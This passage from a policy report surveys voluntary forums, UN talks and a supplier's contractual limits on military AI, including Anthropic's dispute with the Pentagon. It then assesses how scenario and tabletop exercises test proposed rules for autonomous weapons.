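The list of endorsers is also largely European. Of the 45 states, 31 belong to the Council of Europe, and only Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal are in Africa. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, four of the five countries that left the landmine treaty, are not on the list. The Spanish ministry gives no reasons for any absence.

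In February RSIS could not tell whether there would be a fourth summit, but in June Kenya announced that it would host one in Nairobi in April 2027. Just Security suggests that the organisers use it to give countries of the global south better access to the companies developing the technology. This seems more useful than producing a fourth document.

### What the Global Commission recommended

The Netherlands and South Korea also set up a Global Commission on REAIM. Jimena Viveros, one of its members, told the panel at which Noorman spoke that it had about 18 commissioners and 40 experts. It published its report in September 2025, and RSIS lists five core recommendations:

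- anchor the development and use of military AI in ethical principles and international law
- adopt national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life
- conclude a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons
- establish a permanent mechanism for dialogue
- create a central network of experts to spread knowledge and build capacity

Only the first two appear in *Pathways to Action*. Governments left out the three that would have required them to negotiate a treaty or pay for a new institution. The nuclear omission was a step backwards, since the Seoul document had affirmed human control over decisions on nuclear weapons. The omission did not surprise RSIS, because every nuclear-armed state had voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons.

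None of the five asks for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The commission demands new binding law only on the subject where nuclear powers are least likely to accept it.

### The American Political Declaration

The United States announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first REAIM summit and revised it that November. The more than 50 states that endorsed it pledged to hold legal reviews, train the people who use military AI, test systems for defined uses and have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones. They also pledged to maintain the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

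Companies had no formal part in the declaration, although much of it concerned how engineers should design and test systems. Its main attraction was that its sponsor, a country with some of the most advanced military AI, was asking others to accept standards that it said it would follow itself.

By mid-2026 the United States had suspended its work on the declaration, despite what Just Security describes as considerable support from like-minded states. Endorsers can still apply the text, but without the government that convened them. The landmine treaty, by contrast, has an implementation office and a UN depositary, so it can survive a change of government in Canada.

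The suspension also weakens the American argument in Geneva that states could revise a non-binding document as technology changed, because they can do that only if someone keeps the process going.

### Informal exchanges at the UN, June 2026

From 15 to 17 June 2026, states met in Geneva for the first UN consultation devoted to military AI in general. The General Assembly's mandate, which UNODA quotes, opened the meeting to the "full participation" of the ICRC, academia and civil society, "including the scientific and technical community and industry". These terms are far more generous than the CCW's, where NGOs speak by custom. They were also easier for states to grant, because the meeting could not make decisions and its only official output was to be a factual summary for the Assembly's First Committee.

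The wider subject let participants discuss weapons and software that the CCW talks mostly leave out. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that speakers discussed the Maven Smart System, which American forces used to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. Maven suggests targets to people, so a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover it. Many governments and NGOs warned that such software speeds up decisions and leaves less time for informed human judgement. Others raised the use of AI in nuclear command. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions to kill.

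The United States did not attend. It had voted against the resolution that convened the meeting, arguing that letting the UN determine the future of AI would violate national sovereignty. Earlier in the year, it had opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies at the UN Disarmament Commission, which is open to all UN members. The Commission then met only informally.

Russia had also voted against the resolution, but it attended and submitted a working paper. According to Just Security, Russia would accept an inclusive dialogue that worked by consensus and involved all the major powers. It called REAIM, to which it had not been invited, "destructive". It then proposed holding the dialogue in the Disarmament Commission, which also works by consensus and which the United States had just kept from meeting formally.

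These conditions would let either the United States or Russia stop the process. If the United States stays away, Russia can say that a major power is missing. If it takes part, either country can withhold consensus. Klare adds that Russia adamantly opposed any binding measures.

China voted for the resolution and criticised the United States for weak oversight of its AI companies. Like most states, it supported a new UN process. Many states favoured an open-ended working group, which any UN member state can join, with a mandate to work on specific topics such as confidence-building. According to Just Security, requiring consensus for any outcome could make Russia and the United States more open to such a group. But it would also let any one state block an outcome, which is the CCW's main weakness.

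On 30 October, 171 states in the First Committee supported a new Dutch and South Korean resolution that provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). The phrase "structured dialogue" suggests something looser than a working group, though it still goes further than a single three-day meeting.

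### UNIDIR as a go-between

UNIDIR does much of the work between REAIM summits. In 2025 it facilitated five regional consultations for the REAIM hosts, held in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. States discussed their policies and their views of REAIM, and companies, NGOs and academics also gave their views. Each consultation included a tabletop exercise.

*The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, a report by Afina, who attended all five, finds that participants had become more specific about companies since 2024. They pointed out that firms influence military AI through design, data and testing, and after the sale through maintenance and support. This later involvement matters for weapon reviews because the company may be the first to know that an update has made a review out of date.

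Many states also told UNIDIR that they preferred to hold talks between governments at the UN rather than in outside initiatives. They wanted REAIM to focus on putting principles into practice and not compete with UN processes. In Latin America, the consultation covered the military as well as police and border forces, though the CCW and most REAIM documents do not cover police or border forces.

UNIDIR has a separate channel to industry through the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics, a series of meetings it started in 2024 with Microsoft as a partner. On 17 June 2026 it launched a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which combines research, training and dialogue. A global conference on the same subjects took place over the next two days. Companies that will not speak at treaty meetings may well speak at these events, because nobody there is drafting rules for them.

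The consultations' findings warrant some caution. South Korea and Spain, two of the summit hosts, paid for Afina's study, and Microsoft is one of the supporters of the UNIDIR programme that produced it. The study credits regional dialogue with a "catalytic effect" on national strategies and practices, but the evidence is largely states' accounts of their own progress, at a time when governments were writing AI strategies anyway.

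### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

A supplier can also set its own limits. In July 2025 the American AI company Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US defence department, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

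The dispute over those terms then developed quickly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the early dates from the appeals court's opinion:

- January 2026: Defence secretary Pete Hegseth orders the department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.
- 24 February: Hegseth demands that Anthropic accept such a term within three days. Two days later it refuses.
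- 3 March: Hegseth formally finds that using Claude in the department's systems is a significant supply chain risk. An order to remove it within 180 days follows on 6 March.
- August: A federal judge in San Francisco strikes down a parallel designation under a different law, and blocks both a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that military contractors stop doing business with it.
- 25 September: An appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation by two votes to one.
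- 13 October: Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

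Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, but the majority of the Washington court rejected that claim and thought the designation reasonable. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

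The department has a reasonable case. An elected government answers to voters and courts for how it fights, whereas a supplier answers mainly to its owners, and an army cannot base its plans on software that may refuse a lawful order. Still, if the department disliked the terms, it could have declined to buy Claude without labelling Anthropic a security risk. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument for a rehearing, that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Anthropic told the courts that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and other suppliers will have noticed.

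Even without a hostile customer, a contract term has limited reach. It covers only one company's product, and some weapons, such as the Harpy, can find the radars they target without a language model. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, having awarded similar contracts to OpenAI in June 2025 and to Google and xAI in July. Such a term is hard to enforce once a model runs on classified computers, where the company may see little of how it is used. An army that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them after the supplier objects.

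Companies can also change their positions. After its staff protested against work on an early version of Maven, Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025. Anthropic says it objects to autonomous weapons because AI is not yet reliable enough, an objection that would no longer apply if the technology improved sufficiently.

But the contract set a specific limit on how a major military power could use a specific system, which no forum had done. The department took the limit seriously enough to spend most of a year fighting it.

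### The private security association

The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) in Geneva gives companies a formal vote and makes them answer complaints. Its member companies guard embassies, mines and aid convoys. It grew out of the war in Iraq, where guards from the American firm Blackwater killed 17 people in Nisour Square, Baghdad, in 2007. Companies signed a code of conduct in 2010, and three years later they founded the association with governments and NGOs to oversee it.

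Companies, governments and civil society each hold four of the 12 seats on the board. Members seek consensus first. If they do not reach it, a decision needs eight votes, including at least two from each group. The company and government members together have eight votes, but they cannot pass a measure without two votes from civil society. Likewise, three of the four company members can block a measure that their industry dislikes. Unlike in the CCW, no single member has a veto.

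Anyone who believes that a member company harmed them by breaking the code can complain to the association. The secretariat normally directs them to the company's own grievance procedure, which the code requires. If that procedure is unfair or does not work, the association can review it, offer mediation and recommend a remedy. The board can suspend or expel a company that refuses to cooperate, but it cannot award damages.

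The association's record is modest. When it opened in 2013, 708 companies had signed the code, which committed them to little in practice because no one oversaw it. Only 135 companies, fewer than a fifth of that number, became founding members. Complaints have been few, many of them from guards about pay and working hours, and companies seem to have lost membership mostly for missing certification or administrative requirements. This could mean that members behave well, or equally that people hurt by guards have never heard of the association in Geneva.

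Membership is valuable mostly because some customers require it. Swiss law requires security companies that operate abroad from Switzerland to follow the code, and the US State Department has made membership a condition for large contracts to guard its diplomats. Russia's Wagner Group, whose main customers made no such demand, never joined.

Nobody appears to have worked out a proposal to copy ICoCA for military AI, so it serves only as a comparison here. The association has studied how its members use surveillance and other digital tools, but that work concerns guards, not weapons makers.

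ICoCA's board would be the easiest part to copy. Its complaints process would be harder, because a family whose lorry was destroyed by a drone may learn which army sent the drone but not which company trained the targeting model. The biggest difficulty is that ICoCA works where governments refuse to hire firms outside it, and in 2026 the largest buyer of military AI excluded a supplier for insisting on limits. Smaller buyers could still try to set conditions together. The 45 states that endorsed *Pathways to Action* include several with large defence budgets, and they could require suppliers to keep logs and report failures to a joint board as a condition of sale.

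### Whether voluntary forums delay law

Opponents of a treaty can point to summits and declarations as evidence that governments are already dealing with the problem. The United States and Russia preferred voluntary guidelines in Geneva. A foreign ministry that has just endorsed principles may also feel less pressure to negotiate binding rules.

The pattern of support in 2026 does not fit this charge very well. The two governments that did most to stop treaty negotiations had not endorsed *Pathways to Action*. The United States also skipped the June exchanges and had suspended its own declaration, so it was hardly using these forums as a substitute for law. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama evidently did not treat voluntary work as a replacement for a treaty, since all four endorsed the A Coruña text in the same year they proposed one-year treaty talks. Wörgetter had said in 2025 that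 Austria supported both REAIM and the American declaration.

Supporters of the forums also argue that AI is a "multifaceted issue that requires a multifaceted response", as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin put it in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the SIPRI yearbook. The forums do cover software such as Maven, nuclear command systems and the engineers who choose what an operator sees on a screen. But after three REAIM summits no company has taken on an obligation through the forums, and the evidence that they have changed how any army buys or uses AI comes mostly from governments' own accounts.

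The charge is more convincing when it is about time and staff. Just Security warns that overlapping processes are unlikely to help states agree on a binding instrument, and mentions fatigue after recent UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space. In 2027 the REAIM summit in Nairobi falls between the experts' two sessions on autonomous weapons, and the General Assembly's structured dialogue must also be scheduled. A ministry with one disarmament diplomat will have to choose which of these meetings to prepare for.

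## Testing proposed rules with scenarios and tabletop exercises

In a scenario exercise, organisers describe an invented military case and ask participants what a rule should allow. Research institutes have run several on autonomous weapons since 2019. These exercises are good at showing where lawyers, officers and engineers disagree about acceptable uses. But hardly any participants have had to play a government that blocks decisions or hides evidence, so the exercises show little about how a treaty would work if a government did this.

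### How a scenario exercise works

The drafts of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) long asked for "context-appropriate" human control, a phrase that nobody can apply without a context. A scenario exercise supplies one:

1. The organisers fix a case by describing the weapon, the target, the surroundings and what the commander knows.
2. Each participant answers whether the rule permits the attack and gives a reason.
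3. The organisers change one feature, such as the presence of civilians, and ask again.
4. They record which answers changed and where participants still disagree.

Suppose a military lawyer accepts an autonomous attack on a tank in an empty valley but rejects it when the tank is next to a village. The village made the difference, because nothing else changed. If the organisers had also replaced the weapon's software between the two questions, they would not know which change the lawyer was reacting to.

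SIPRI turned to this method because governments found it hard to specify limits in the abstract. Bruun (2024), in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adds that people in the debate usually have different weapons in mind. One delegate may be thinking of a ship's gun that shoots down missiles and another of a swarm that targets soldiers, and they can argue without realizing they mean different weapons.

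A tabletop exercise can be a discussion of a scenario or a game in which teams play opposing sides. Both can test whether people understand a rule in the same way, and a game can also test what happens when someone tries to get round it.

### The SIPRI and ICRC workshop of 2019

SIPRI and the ICRC held a two-day workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, with fictional cases on land, at sea, under water and in the air. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, used the discussions and further research to sort the ways of keeping human control into three types:

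- limits on the weapon itself, such as its types of target, its area and time of operation, the force of its warhead and a mechanism that shuts it down if something goes wrong
- measures that shape the surroundings, such as an exclusion zone for civilian ships or barriers and warning signs on land
- arrangements that let a person supervise the weapon and step in

Limits on area and time leave less room for circumstances to change after someone has judged an attack lawful. People supervising a machine find it hard to stay attentive, and they generally do better in an active role. Boulanin and colleagues also warned that a weapon may be autonomous in practice if its operator approves each target the computer proposes without scrutinizing it. They concluded that armies would have to combine all three types of control in every foreseeable situation, in proportions that depend on the case.

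These conclusions are the authors' own, and the participants did not have to endorse them, so the study is not evidence of agreement among experts. But all three types were used again, in the ICRC's 2021 position and on the answer sheets for SIPRI's 2024 exercise.

### UNIDIR's six regional exercises

UNIDIR ran its exercises between September 2020 and June 2021 for 198 experts from 75 countries. Governments nominated some of the experts and UNIDIR invited the others. The published list names 71 of the 75 countries, including India, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, but it doesn't name China or Israel.

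Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand (2021), in *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, divided an attack into five steps: finding the target, fixing and tracking it, making the final legal and risk checks, engaging it, and assessing the result. For each step, participants chose one of four levels of human control:

- full direct control, in which the weapon has no autonomy
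- "in the loop", in which the weapon does the task but a person must approve specific actions
- "on the loop", in which a person supervises and can correct or abort
- "off the loop", in which nobody supervises or intervenes

They first answered for an attack in general and then for each of four land scenarios in a war between two states. The scenarios differed in, among other things, whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether its location was known, whether people were inside it, and whether the risk to civilians was high or low.

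Participants were most willing to accept autonomy in finding, fixing and tracking targets. For the final checks, they wanted more human involvement where the risk to civilians was high. In those cases, lawyers leaned towards full direct control, while engineers and officers would also accept a weapon that needed a person's approval. In most scenarios, participants wanted the strictest control over engaging the target. The exception was a target in a known place with little or no risk to civilians, where answers were spread almost equally across all four levels of control.

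Assessing the result produced the widest range of answers, although no weapon fires at that stage. The lawyers' and engineers' caution makes sense, because an army that wrongly concludes a target survived may attack again.

Some of the differences between professions came from the exercise's design. UNIDIR asked each group for the "most suitable" level of control, but engineers judged what was technically feasible, officers what was militarily useful, and lawyers what was legal. When lawyers chose stricter control than officers, it was partly because they were answering a different question. UNIDIR used the scores to start discussions, not as statistics.

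Persi Paoli and colleagues found no consensus among participants. Few chose either extreme, and no scenario produced a clear group preference for permitting or prohibiting every degree of autonomy at every step. They still concluded that a weapon performing all five steps without any human control or supervision would be technically infeasible, militarily undesirable and legally impermissible. The claim about feasibility looks too strong, at least for simple targets. The Harpy can already find, identify and hit a radar without supervision, though it destroys itself before the fifth step.

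The exercises also left out weapon reviews, testing and decisions to buy a weapon, all of which the GGE was discussing. The scenarios gave no information about the enemy's capabilities, which some participants considered essential to their answers, since an enemy that jams radio links can turn a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one.

### Alpha-100 and Beta-100

On 22 and 23 January 2024, SIPRI presented two fictional loitering munitions in much more detail to a smaller group of 25 participants. Most were military lawyers and government advisers, and some were experts from NGOs, universities and the ICRC. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

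Alpha-100 attacks tanks and other armoured vehicles. It can circle over 20 square kilometres for up to two hours, comparing the shape, heat and height of objects with a library of enemy vehicles. Its accuracy is 85 per cent in open terrain and clear weather but 65 per cent in cluttered surroundings, and its designers have not trained it to recognise civilian objects. It is meant for places without a radio link, where nobody can call it back. Beta-100 attacks armed people in uniform, mainly in trenches, for up to 20 minutes. Its designers have programmed it not to attack anyone who raises their arms in surrender.

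In the first round, participants judged each design roughly as they would in a weapon review. They marked each one on a form as permissible, permissible with limits or off-limits, and said whether their reasons were legal, ethical, operational or political. In the second round, they read a description of a mission and listed the restrictions it would need. The rounds followed the two-tier approach, with prohibitions first and restrictions second.

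| Case | How participants judged it |
|---|---|
| Attacking tanks where there are no civilians | Most accepted it |
| Attacking pick-up trucks with mounted weapons, with civilians possibly present | More than half would never allow it |
| Attacking soldiers in trenches | Evenly split |
| Attacking civilians who take part in fighting, recognised by a weapon and an aggressive posture | All rejected it |
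| Recognising targets with software developed by machine learning | About half rejected it |
| Continuing to learn new target criteria after launch | Most rejected it |

Participants judged tanks and pick-up trucks differently mainly because a truck, like the bus in the ICRC's example, may stop being a lawful target after launch. A few objected even to attacks on tanks, because tanks have people inside. Some also doubted that software could tell a weapon mounted on a truck from a civilian object of similar shape. Those who would allow such attacks wanted strict limits on place and time, and some argued that an autonomous weapon might be better than the alternative.

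Participants disagreed about the law as well as the technology in the trench scenario. One side held that no software could reliably recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. The other replied that the user makes this judgement when activating the weapon, and that the law tolerates some delay before the strike. Several participants saw no firm legal basis for a ban but would still refuse to use such a weapon, often on ethical grounds they did not explain in much depth.

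Machine learning raised Alpha-100's accuracy from 85 to 95 per cent, but about half of the group would still have ruled it out, because users could not understand how the software reached its results. Negotiators face a choice here, because a rule that requires people to be able to explain a weapon's decisions might exclude the version that makes fewer mistakes.

Bruun's most useful finding for drafting a treaty is that most participants found a case problematic or impermissible once it involved more than one source of unpredictability. The three sources that worried them were the software, a target whose legal status can change, and surroundings where civilians may appear. The CCW already contains a rule based on a combination of circumstances. Its protocol on incendiary weapons prohibits dropping them from aircraft on a military target within a concentration of civilians, but does not ban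 the weapons altogether. The GGE's December 2025 text listed limits on targets, area and time separately, which leaves open how strict one limit must be when another is loose.

Participants agreed more readily on duties than on bans. They thought users should know how a weapon performs and fails, and how civilians move in and around the target area. They also wanted clear responsibilities for everyone from the programmer to the commander.

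SIPRI sometimes changed several features at once. In the first variation of Alpha-100, it introduced machine learning, raised the accuracy, enabled the weapon to distinguish tanks from buses, added an automatic shutdown near civilian objects and moved the attack to an area where civilians might be present. Participants could separate some of these effects in discussion, but their marks on the form could not show the effect of each change.

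The accuracy figures were also ambiguous. An accuracy of 85 per cent could mean that Alpha-100 overlooks 15 of every 100 tanks, which mostly harms the army using it, or that it mistakes 15 of every 100 tractors for tanks. Many participants thought 85 per cent too low in any context. Others would accept it if a failed munition simply hit the ground. To judge the danger to civilians, participants needed to know how often the weapon attacks something that is not a target.

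### What a limit on area achieves

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an army sends anti-armour munitions like Alpha-100 over 100 square kilometres of farmland containing 50 civilian vehicles. The munitions look at each vehicle once and mistake it for a tank 1 per cent of the time. The number of wrongful attacks to expect is

*E* = *d* × *A* × *p*

where *d* is the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre, *A* is the area and *p* is the chance of misidentifying a vehicle. This gives 0.5 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5 wrongful attacks, or one for every two missions on average. If a treaty confines the weapon to 4 square kilometres with the same density of traffic, there are 2 vehicles and the figure falls to 0.02, or one for every fifty missions.

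The calculation assumes that the army has a munition for every vehicle the software labels a tank. If the army has only one munition and it meets no real tank, its chance of hitting a civilian vehicle is about 39 per cent in the large area and 2 per cent in the small one.

The limit works this well only if the weapon scans each vehicle once. Suppose a munition needs 40 minutes to search the whole 100 square kilometres. If it spends the same 40 minutes over 4 square kilometres, it can scan each of the two vehicles 25 times, for the same total of 50 scans as before. If each scan carries a separate 1 per cent chance of error, the expected number of misidentifications is again 0.5. The expected number of destroyed vehicles is slightly lower, at 0.44, because the weapon cannot destroy the same vehicle twice. To reduce the expected number of misidentifications to 0.02, the munition would have to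 stop after 96 seconds.

If a particular tractor always resembles a tank from above, looking at it again adds little risk, and the limit on area keeps most of its value. If the errors come from passing shadows or dust, each look adds a new chance of error. Real errors probably fall between these two cases, so negotiators who want a predictable benefit need to limit both area and time.

The rules also need to limit the number of munitions. An army could send 25 munitions, each confined to its own 4 square kilometres, and cover all 100 square kilometres again. Each munition would stay within its area limit, but the expected number of wrongful attacks would return to 0.5. The GGE's December 2025 text partly dealt with this by asking states to limit the number of engagements as well.

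An area's location can matter more than its size. Four square kilometres around a market might contain all 50 vehicles. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. If the commander's information is right, this rule would reduce the figure to zero for an area of any size. A smaller area is also less useful militarily because it is less likely to contain a tank.

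Calculating the risk as 0.02 does not settle whether it is acceptable. Under IHL, the answer may depend on whether the target is a tank about to shell a town or one parked in a depot, and a commander who could have used a supervised weapon would have to explain why they did not. Someone who objects to a machine choosing any target would reject the attack even if the risk were zero. A good exercise would present the same case with areas of several sizes and record who changes their answer, because participants who reject the attack at every size are objecting to something other than the risk.

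### From regional consultations to the 2026 compendium

UNIDIR used scenarios again in consultations in The Hague, Brasília, Pretoria and Singapore between November 2024 and February 2025. Most participants were government experts on law, policy and defence. *Regional Perspectives on the Application of IHL to LAWS* (Afina, 2025) found that many of their disagreements were older than autonomous weapons. For example, states already disagreed about when a civilian is taking a direct part in fighting.

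Some of the useful details concerned local conditions. In some places, farmers normally carry guns to protect their livestock, and a weapon whose software was trained on pictures from elsewhere could mistake them for combatants. Diplomats at the consultations particularly valued hearing from military officers. Afina reports that participants in all four cities wanted more exercises.

UNIDIR published a collection of scenarios on 15 June 2026 and launched it on 3 July, for governments and others to use in their own exercises. According to UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026), the collection has 43 scenarios, of which 29 are set in an invented war between two states, Alpha and Beta, and the rest in a conflict between Alpha and an armed group. The scenarios range from attacks on a convoy to a submarine contact near an undersea cable.

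Each scenario in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) has a story, a mission, possible uses of an autonomous weapon and a set of legal questions. Users can alter variables such as the reliability of intelligence, the presence of civilians or the state of communications. Each variable has a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version. For a road in the target area, the favourable version might be that no civilians use it, the adverse version that families are fleeing along it, and the uncertain version that the latest pictures of it are six hours old. The uncertain version is probably the most realistic and the easiest to leave out of an abstract discussion.

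The scenarios do not specify a weapon. An army can ask where it could lawfully use a weapon it already owns, or start from a mission and work out how precise and controllable a weapon would have to be. Users add their own doctrine and rules of engagement, which the person running the exercise must keep separate from the original story. Two governments can therefore compare their conclusions without revealing the details of their weapons.

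UNIDIR deliberately left answers out of its compendium of scenarios, which makes it acceptable to states that disagree about a treaty. But states' results can't be compared unless they share them, and they aren't obliged to. UNIDIR also asks facilitators to steer participants away from general political debate about autonomous weapons, so the compendium is little help in deciding whether a treaty is necessary. Every scenario takes place in an armed conflict, so the compendium also leaves out most police and border work.

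UNIDIR plans briefings, workshops in individual countries and a digital version. The GGE could use these to test its own disputed wording before its March 2027 session. The September 2026 report refers to "control and human judgment". Participants could say whether a commander meets that standard when launching Alpha-100 into an area without a radio link, where the commander can no longer stop it. If lawyers gave opposite answers, the drafters would know that this wording needs to be clearer.

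### Simulated negotiations

Chatham House, a London research institute, came closest to testing institutions with a negotiation game it held in October 2016. In the game's scenario, which Parakilas and Wickett (2017) describe in *Transatlantic Rifts*, China attacks a Vietnamese naval base with autonomous aircraft and kills many civilians, including staff at a nearby Red Cross medical facility. Western governments then meet under UN auspices to negotiate a code of conduct.

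The 25 participants played seven states, the EU, NATO, the UN, NGOs and industry. Some had secret instructions. The American and British government players knew that the United States had a similar prototype, and the Israeli team knew that Israeli firms had helped China develop its weapon. Each national team started from a draft based on the 2013 report by the UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns.

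None of the state players would consider a moratorium on developing or using autonomous weapons. They widely agreed that "metrics" for evaluating the weapons' performance would endanger military and industrial secrets. The NGO players quickly agreed on a joint campaign for a ban but made little headway with governments. Players from the defence industry feared that governments would regulate companies instead of themselves, while those from the technology industry quietly supported the NGOs.

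Some of this resembles what happened later, especially the resistance to measurable standards. But the players found no major division between the United States and Europe, and one had appeared by October 2026, when the United States voted against treaty negotiations while Austria, Belgium and Ireland were proposing to finish them within a year. Parakilas and Wickett had warned that such a split might appear if the weapons became common, so their analysis held up better than the game.

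Nobody in the game played Russia or China, the most difficult participants, although a Chinese attack had started the crisis. The players wrote a code but did not have to apply it, so the game did not test whether governments would keep their promises.

Newer simulations serve mainly to teach. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 3* (2026) describes a mock GGE session in which scientists and policymakers swapped roles and had to choose between a ban, a moratorium and regulation. The University of Geneva planned a two-day simulation on military AI for students in May 2026, according to the syllabus *Art and Science of Negotiations* (2025).

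John Erath, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, chaired a student simulation of arms treaty talks that came closer to reproducing an institutional problem. The American team needed strict verification to get the treaty through Congress, while others preferred to trust states' own interest in complying. A late compromise would have required several means of verification but given states some choice among them. It attracted interest but not consensus. Although this was a classroom exercise, the American players had to satisfy an imagined legislature, a pressure that experts in a legal discussion never feel.

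A game about armed drones, which UNIDIR held in Geneva on 20 November 2018, comes closest to the right design. Diplomats and military advisers formed four teams, each playing one state against an opponent. Herby (2018) explains in *Tabletop Exercise on Armed UAVs* that the teams reported every move to umpires, who decided what happened next and told the other side. In a scenario about an island dispute, only one team deployed an armed drone, and it did not attack. In a civil war scenario, three of the four teams used theirs, partly because losing a drone would create less pressure to escalate than losing a pilot.

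The organisers surveyed participants before and after the game. Afterwards, significantly more of them thought that international discussions about armed drones were not focused on the right topics. The drones in the game were not autonomous, and the players had no treaty to obey or evade. But UNIDIR included opponents and before-and-after surveys in a one-day event, so organisers who work on autonomous weapons could do the same.

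### How much the exercises prove

Disagreement in these exercises is better evidence than agreement. If experienced lawyers cannot agree whether anyone may use Beta-100 against soldiers in a trench, a rule that merely tells armies to comply with IHL will not settle the matter. A handful of competent people is enough to show this. But when all the participants agree, it may be because the organisers invited people who already thought alike, or because those most likely to object stayed away.

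The circle of experts is also small. Netta Goussac, a lawyer, co-wrote the SIPRI and ICRC study, took part in SIPRI's 2024 exercise and gave legal feedback on UNIDIR's compendium. Afina took part in the same SIPRI exercise before writing UNIDIR's report on the regional consultations and co-writing the compendium. Such experience probably improves the scenarios, but similar conclusions from SIPRI and UNIDIR should not be treated as fully independent.

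Bruun points out that preparing for an exercise takes staff and time, which gives richer governments an advantage. Most of SIPRI's participants were specialists in IHL, which may explain why they explored ethical objections so little. Some people also fear that discussing limits on a weapon makes it seem normal. The compendium carries a notice that it does not endorse autonomous weapons, but a defence ministry could still use it to look for missions where they would be lawful.

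The exercises on autonomous weapons have given nobody an incentive to cheat. The fictional commander wants to obey the law and accurately reports what the weapon can do. Real armies may interpret a target profile too broadly, describe rubber-stamp approval as human control, or report that a civilian area is empty without having checked recently. A limit that works for an honest user may be useless against someone trying to evade it, as the example of 25 munitions in 25 small areas shows.

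None of the organisers used a comparison group. Participants generally said they found the scenarios helpful, but a good lecture might have helped them just as much. UNIDIR could test this by giving half of a group of delegates an exercise and the other half a briefing of equal length, then asking everyone to apply the same paragraph of a proposed rule to a new case. If the delegates who did the exercise were no better at spotting the facts that decide the case, the exercise would have added little beyond what a briefing provides.

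It is also unclear whether the exercises have changed any draft. SIPRI's participants objected to weapons that learn after launch, and the GGE's December 2025 measure against weapons that change their own mission parameters is similar. But neither SIPRI nor UNIDIR appears to have traced a clause to an exercise. The GGE had already mentioned limits on targets, duration and area in its 2023 report, before SIPRI's participants met.

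SIPRI's expert participants broadly agreed that users must be able to anticipate and control what a weapon does. Even so, because some governments disliked the requirement that systems operate predictably and reliably, the GGE dropped it from its final report in September 2026.

### Testing the institutions

An exercise can test whether people applying a rule to the same case reach the same answer. It can also test an institution by showing how members respond when one of them obstructs its work, and whether it can still find out the truth. A rule needs both clear wording and enforcement, so it can fail because nobody can enforce it or because it is too vague for even a capable inspectorate to apply.

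No published exercise on autonomous weapons appears to have tested a treaty's procedures in this way. One possible design would return to Northland's disputed strike on the lorry in Southland. Separate teams would play both governments, the other parties to the treaty, the inspectors, an NGO monitor and the drone's manufacturer. The umpires would decide beforehand whether a pilot or the software had chosen the lorry. They would tell only Northland, and then introduce four problems:

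- **A veto.** The parties need consensus to send investigators, and Northland has secret orders to prevent it, much as objectors kept a treaty mandate off the table in November 2026. The organisers repeat the game with a two-thirds rule and compare how often the investigators get to work.
- **A withheld log.** Northland says that a fire destroyed the recording. In half of the games this is true, and in the other half the army is hiding a violation. The parties must decide whether to hold the missing log against Northland without knowing which.
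- **A software update.** The inspectors examine version 3 on Monday, and Northland may install version 4 on Tuesday. The manufacturer knows about the change but would lose a contract by reporting it.
- **A withdrawal.** Northland gives notice that it is leaving, as five states did with the landmine treaty in 2025. The organisers record whether the inquiry finishes before the notice takes effect and whether other governments follow.

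The exercise would need to reward players for military advantage. Otherwise, Northland's team would have no reason to conceal the software, and the treaty would look stronger than it is. The NGO monitor could start with photographs of the wreckage and the names of witnesses but have no right to enter Northland. The organisers could then see whether the monitor's evidence influences the other governments when official inspections are blocked.

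A single game provides little evidence, because one stubborn or persuasive player could decide the outcome. Suppose the organisers run the game 20 times with different people, and each time the inspectors have to say whether the pilot or the software chose the target. If they are right in 12 games, they may just be guessing, since someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about a quarter of the time. If they are right in 16, luck is an unlikely explanation, since a coin would do at least as well less than 1 per cent of the time.

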